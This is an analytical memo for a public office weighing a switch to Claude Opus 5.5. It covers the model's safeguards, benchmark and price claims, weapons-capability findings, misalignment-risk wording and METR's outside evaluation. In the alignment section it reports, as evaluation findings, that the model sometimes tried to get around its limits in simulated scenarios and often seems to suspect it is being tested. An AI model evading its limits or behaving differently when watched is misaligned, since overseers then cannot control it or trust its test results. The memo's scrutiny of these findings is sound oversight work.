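The safeguards on Opus 5.5 are worth asking the supplier about, because published accounts of them differ. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that the model has the same protective measures as Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, however, says that its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, with a temporarily wider safety margin while the company reduces false alarms. Opus 5 had much lighter filters, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July, predicted would step in about 85% less often than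 Fable 5's. The heating office won't notice the difference, but the county's software team might find that the new model blocks work Opus 5 allowed.

### Fable 5.1's level "on most work"

Opus 5.5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's published results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on complex command-line tasks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) lists scores of 66.4% for Opus 5.5, 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. On GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, Opus 5.5 has 1,846 points and Fable 5.1 has 1,735. These points are Elo ratings, and on the usual Elo scale a 111-point lead means winning about 65% of direct comparisons.

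According to Mynavi News, Anthropic warns that small gaps in scores no longer reliably track differences in real use, and says that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are closer in practice than their scores suggest. The warning is to the company's credit, but it also means that the claim of equal performance depends partly on Anthropic's own experience with the models, which outsiders can't examine.

GDPval-AA is the better evidence for a claim about "most work" because it covers many occupations. The new model could have a better average and still be worse at some jobs, so the aide should ask for results by occupation. Scores on a command-line test are weak evidence of how well a model would handle heating grants. AutomationBench is more relevant because it tests whether a model can complete business tasks from start to finish. Astra beats Opus 5.5 on that test and on Terminal-Bench-Science, so the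 claim that Opus 5.5 is "the new leading model" holds for only some of the tests in Anthropic's own table.

The Terminal-Bench score also needs an outside comparison. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same 66.4%, but the figure came from Anthropic, so the article doesn't independently confirm it. A useful outside result would come from someone who ran version 4.0 of the test on both models and published the harness, effort setting and number of attempts. Until the aide finds one, the record should describe the score as Anthropic's own.

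The number of tasks also matters. If each model took the test once, the test would need about 170 tasks for a gap of 10.6 points to reach two standard errors. With only 100 tasks, luck could explain the gap. Repeated runs would make a smaller test more informative, so the letter to Anthropic should ask how many tasks the test had and how many times each model took it.

Deloitte's consulting arm, an early customer, found that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews, compared with 56% for Opus 5 at high effort, according to Help Net Security. This is evidence that Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5, but it doesn't compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1. Customers quoted at a launch are also likely to be satisfied ones.

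### How a 20% price cut becomes a 40% saving

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the price per million tokens fell from $5 to $4 for text the customer sends and from $25 to $20 for text the model writes. Both are cuts of 20%. The price of storing text for reuse (a cache write) also fell by 20%, from $6.25 to $5, and the price of reading the stored text again (a cache read) fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20.

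Let *c* be the share of the old bill that went on cache reads, and *t* the number of tokens the new model uses for a job, divided by the number the old one used. If the mix of tokens stays the same, then

new cost ÷ old cost = *t* × (0.8 − 0.4*c*)

| Kind of work | Cache reads as a share of the old bill | Change in tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents each time | 0% | none | −20% |
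| New documents each time | 0% | 25% fewer | −40% |
| Long agent tasks | 50% | none | −40% |
| Long agent tasks | 50% | 25% fewer | −55% |
| New documents each time | 0% | 35% more | +8% |

The 40% figure is plausible. Exame reports that cache reads make up most of the cost of coding and agent tasks, and for such work the price cuts alone would be enough to reach it. Anthropic also says the model uses fewer tokens per task. In one customer's audit of 200,000 lines of code, Opus 5.5 used about 40% of the tokens that Opus 5 needed, though an announcement is likely to feature a favourable case.

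The last row of the table has a precedent. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. A buyer can therefore compare token prices correctly and still misjudge what a task will cost. When Anthropic had Opus 5.5 convert a program from one language to another, the job cost 51% less than with Fable 5.1, a slightly smaller saving than the 60% difference in token prices would suggest.

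The heating office reads new papers for every application, so it can count on a 20% saving only if token use doesn't rise. Suppose that each of its 12,000 applications takes 10,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer. A year's work would cost $750 with Opus 5 and $600 with Opus 5.5. Even the full 40% saving would be only $300, much less than the cost of the staff time needed to test the new model, so the office has no financial reason to hurry. It should still measure its own cost per application during the trial, including the cost of the model's reasoning, which customers can no longer switch off.

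### CB-1, CB-2 and the move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 abilities, which concern new ones. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The finding on CB-2 relies heavily on an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in its tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. The reasoning is sensible, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5. "Several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on other weaknesses. An official could ask which weaknesses, if any, it improved on and how many more would have to disappear before Anthropic changed its finding,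 but would need a biologist to judge the answer.

Anthropic's description of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, changed from very low in July to low in September. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a review on Mowshowitz's blog, reports the fuller verdict, that Opus 5's risk was very low but higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic cited its August risk report and wrote that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. "Remains" is accurate if the comparison is with August, but a reader who had last looked in July would miss the change.

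The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out between the other two, probably gives the reason. It refers to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. If that is the reason, Anthropic changed the word because it became less sure of its earlier judgement, and the change is not evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

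Anthropic's tests suggest that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Across roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, it tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than either model. Anthropic describes every attempt as minor and says the model reported each one. The aide should ask for the counts, because an 85% fall could be from 200 attempts to 30 or from 20 to 3. The aide should also ask how Anthropic would have found an attempt that the model didn't report.

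There are two reasons not to rely too much on these results. Exame reports that Anthropic admitted the model often seems to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In July, about a month before it adopted the less reassuring wording, the company also called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" on the same kind of audit, so a record score evidently doesn't settle the overall risk.

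A model that behaves well isn't necessarily harder to misuse. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence campaigns. A police oversight committee might care more about the surveillance result in the card than about anything in the announcement.

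### What outsiders confirmed

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes Frontier Design and METR as independent groups that tested the model before launch. The description is fair, but an official can't learn from it what the groups tested.

METR (2026) wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model for ten business days. It used five tasks, including an AI research contest on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

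Anthropic found that the model is far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It describes the outside results as consistent with these findings. METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. METR's work is therefore relevant to only one of the danger findings.

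| Finding | Outside evidence | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Token prices are 20% below Opus 5's | Anyone can read both price lists | Confirmed |
| Running costs are 40% lower | Accounts from selected customers | Plausible; depends on the work |
| Performance matches Fable 5.1 on most work | Customers' accounts, some of which compare it only with Opus 5 | Anthropic's claim |
| No dramatic speed-up of AI research | METR's five tasks over ten business days | Partly supported |
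| CB-1 but not CB-2 | None from METR | Anthropic's finding |
| Low risk from misalignment | None from METR's evaluation of this model | Anthropic's finding |

The aide should ask Anthropic what Frontier Design examined and on what terms, since that work might fill one of these gaps. METR's list of reviews may also include one of the August risk report.

### A judgement the heating office could sign

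> 22 October 2026. The office may test Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 closed files, and may replace Opus 5 with it if it stays within the error limit we have already set. A caseworker will check every list before a letter goes out, and the model will have no access to email, shared folders or the web. We will judge accuracy by our own trial and cost by our own bills. Anthropic's token prices are 20% lower than for Opus 5, but we have not confirmed the claims that the model cuts costs by 40% or matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic applies its safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons to this model. It has found that the model does not reach the level for new weapons of these kinds, and rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment as low. We cannot check these findings, and this approval does not certify them. METR's outside evaluation concerned AI research. We do not know how the model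 behaves when it does not suspect a test, how often its filters will block our work, or whether its weaknesses in biology will last. We will review this decision on 22 April 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, its filters or its data terms.

The office can sign this despite the unknowns because they matter little for a tool that lists missing documents for a caseworker. At the review, the aide should also read what Kinniment and colleagues published in November about public models' abilities in AI research, since METR's September work on Opus 5.5 was only preliminary.

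A legislator judging whether Anthropic should have released the model can't use the same reasoning, because her judgment depends on the dangers the office set aside. On this evidence, she could sign a statement that Anthropic published its findings on weapons and misalignment and that METR's evaluation did not test them. She could attach a letter asking what "low" means, what would move the rating to the next level, and who outside the company has seen the evidence.
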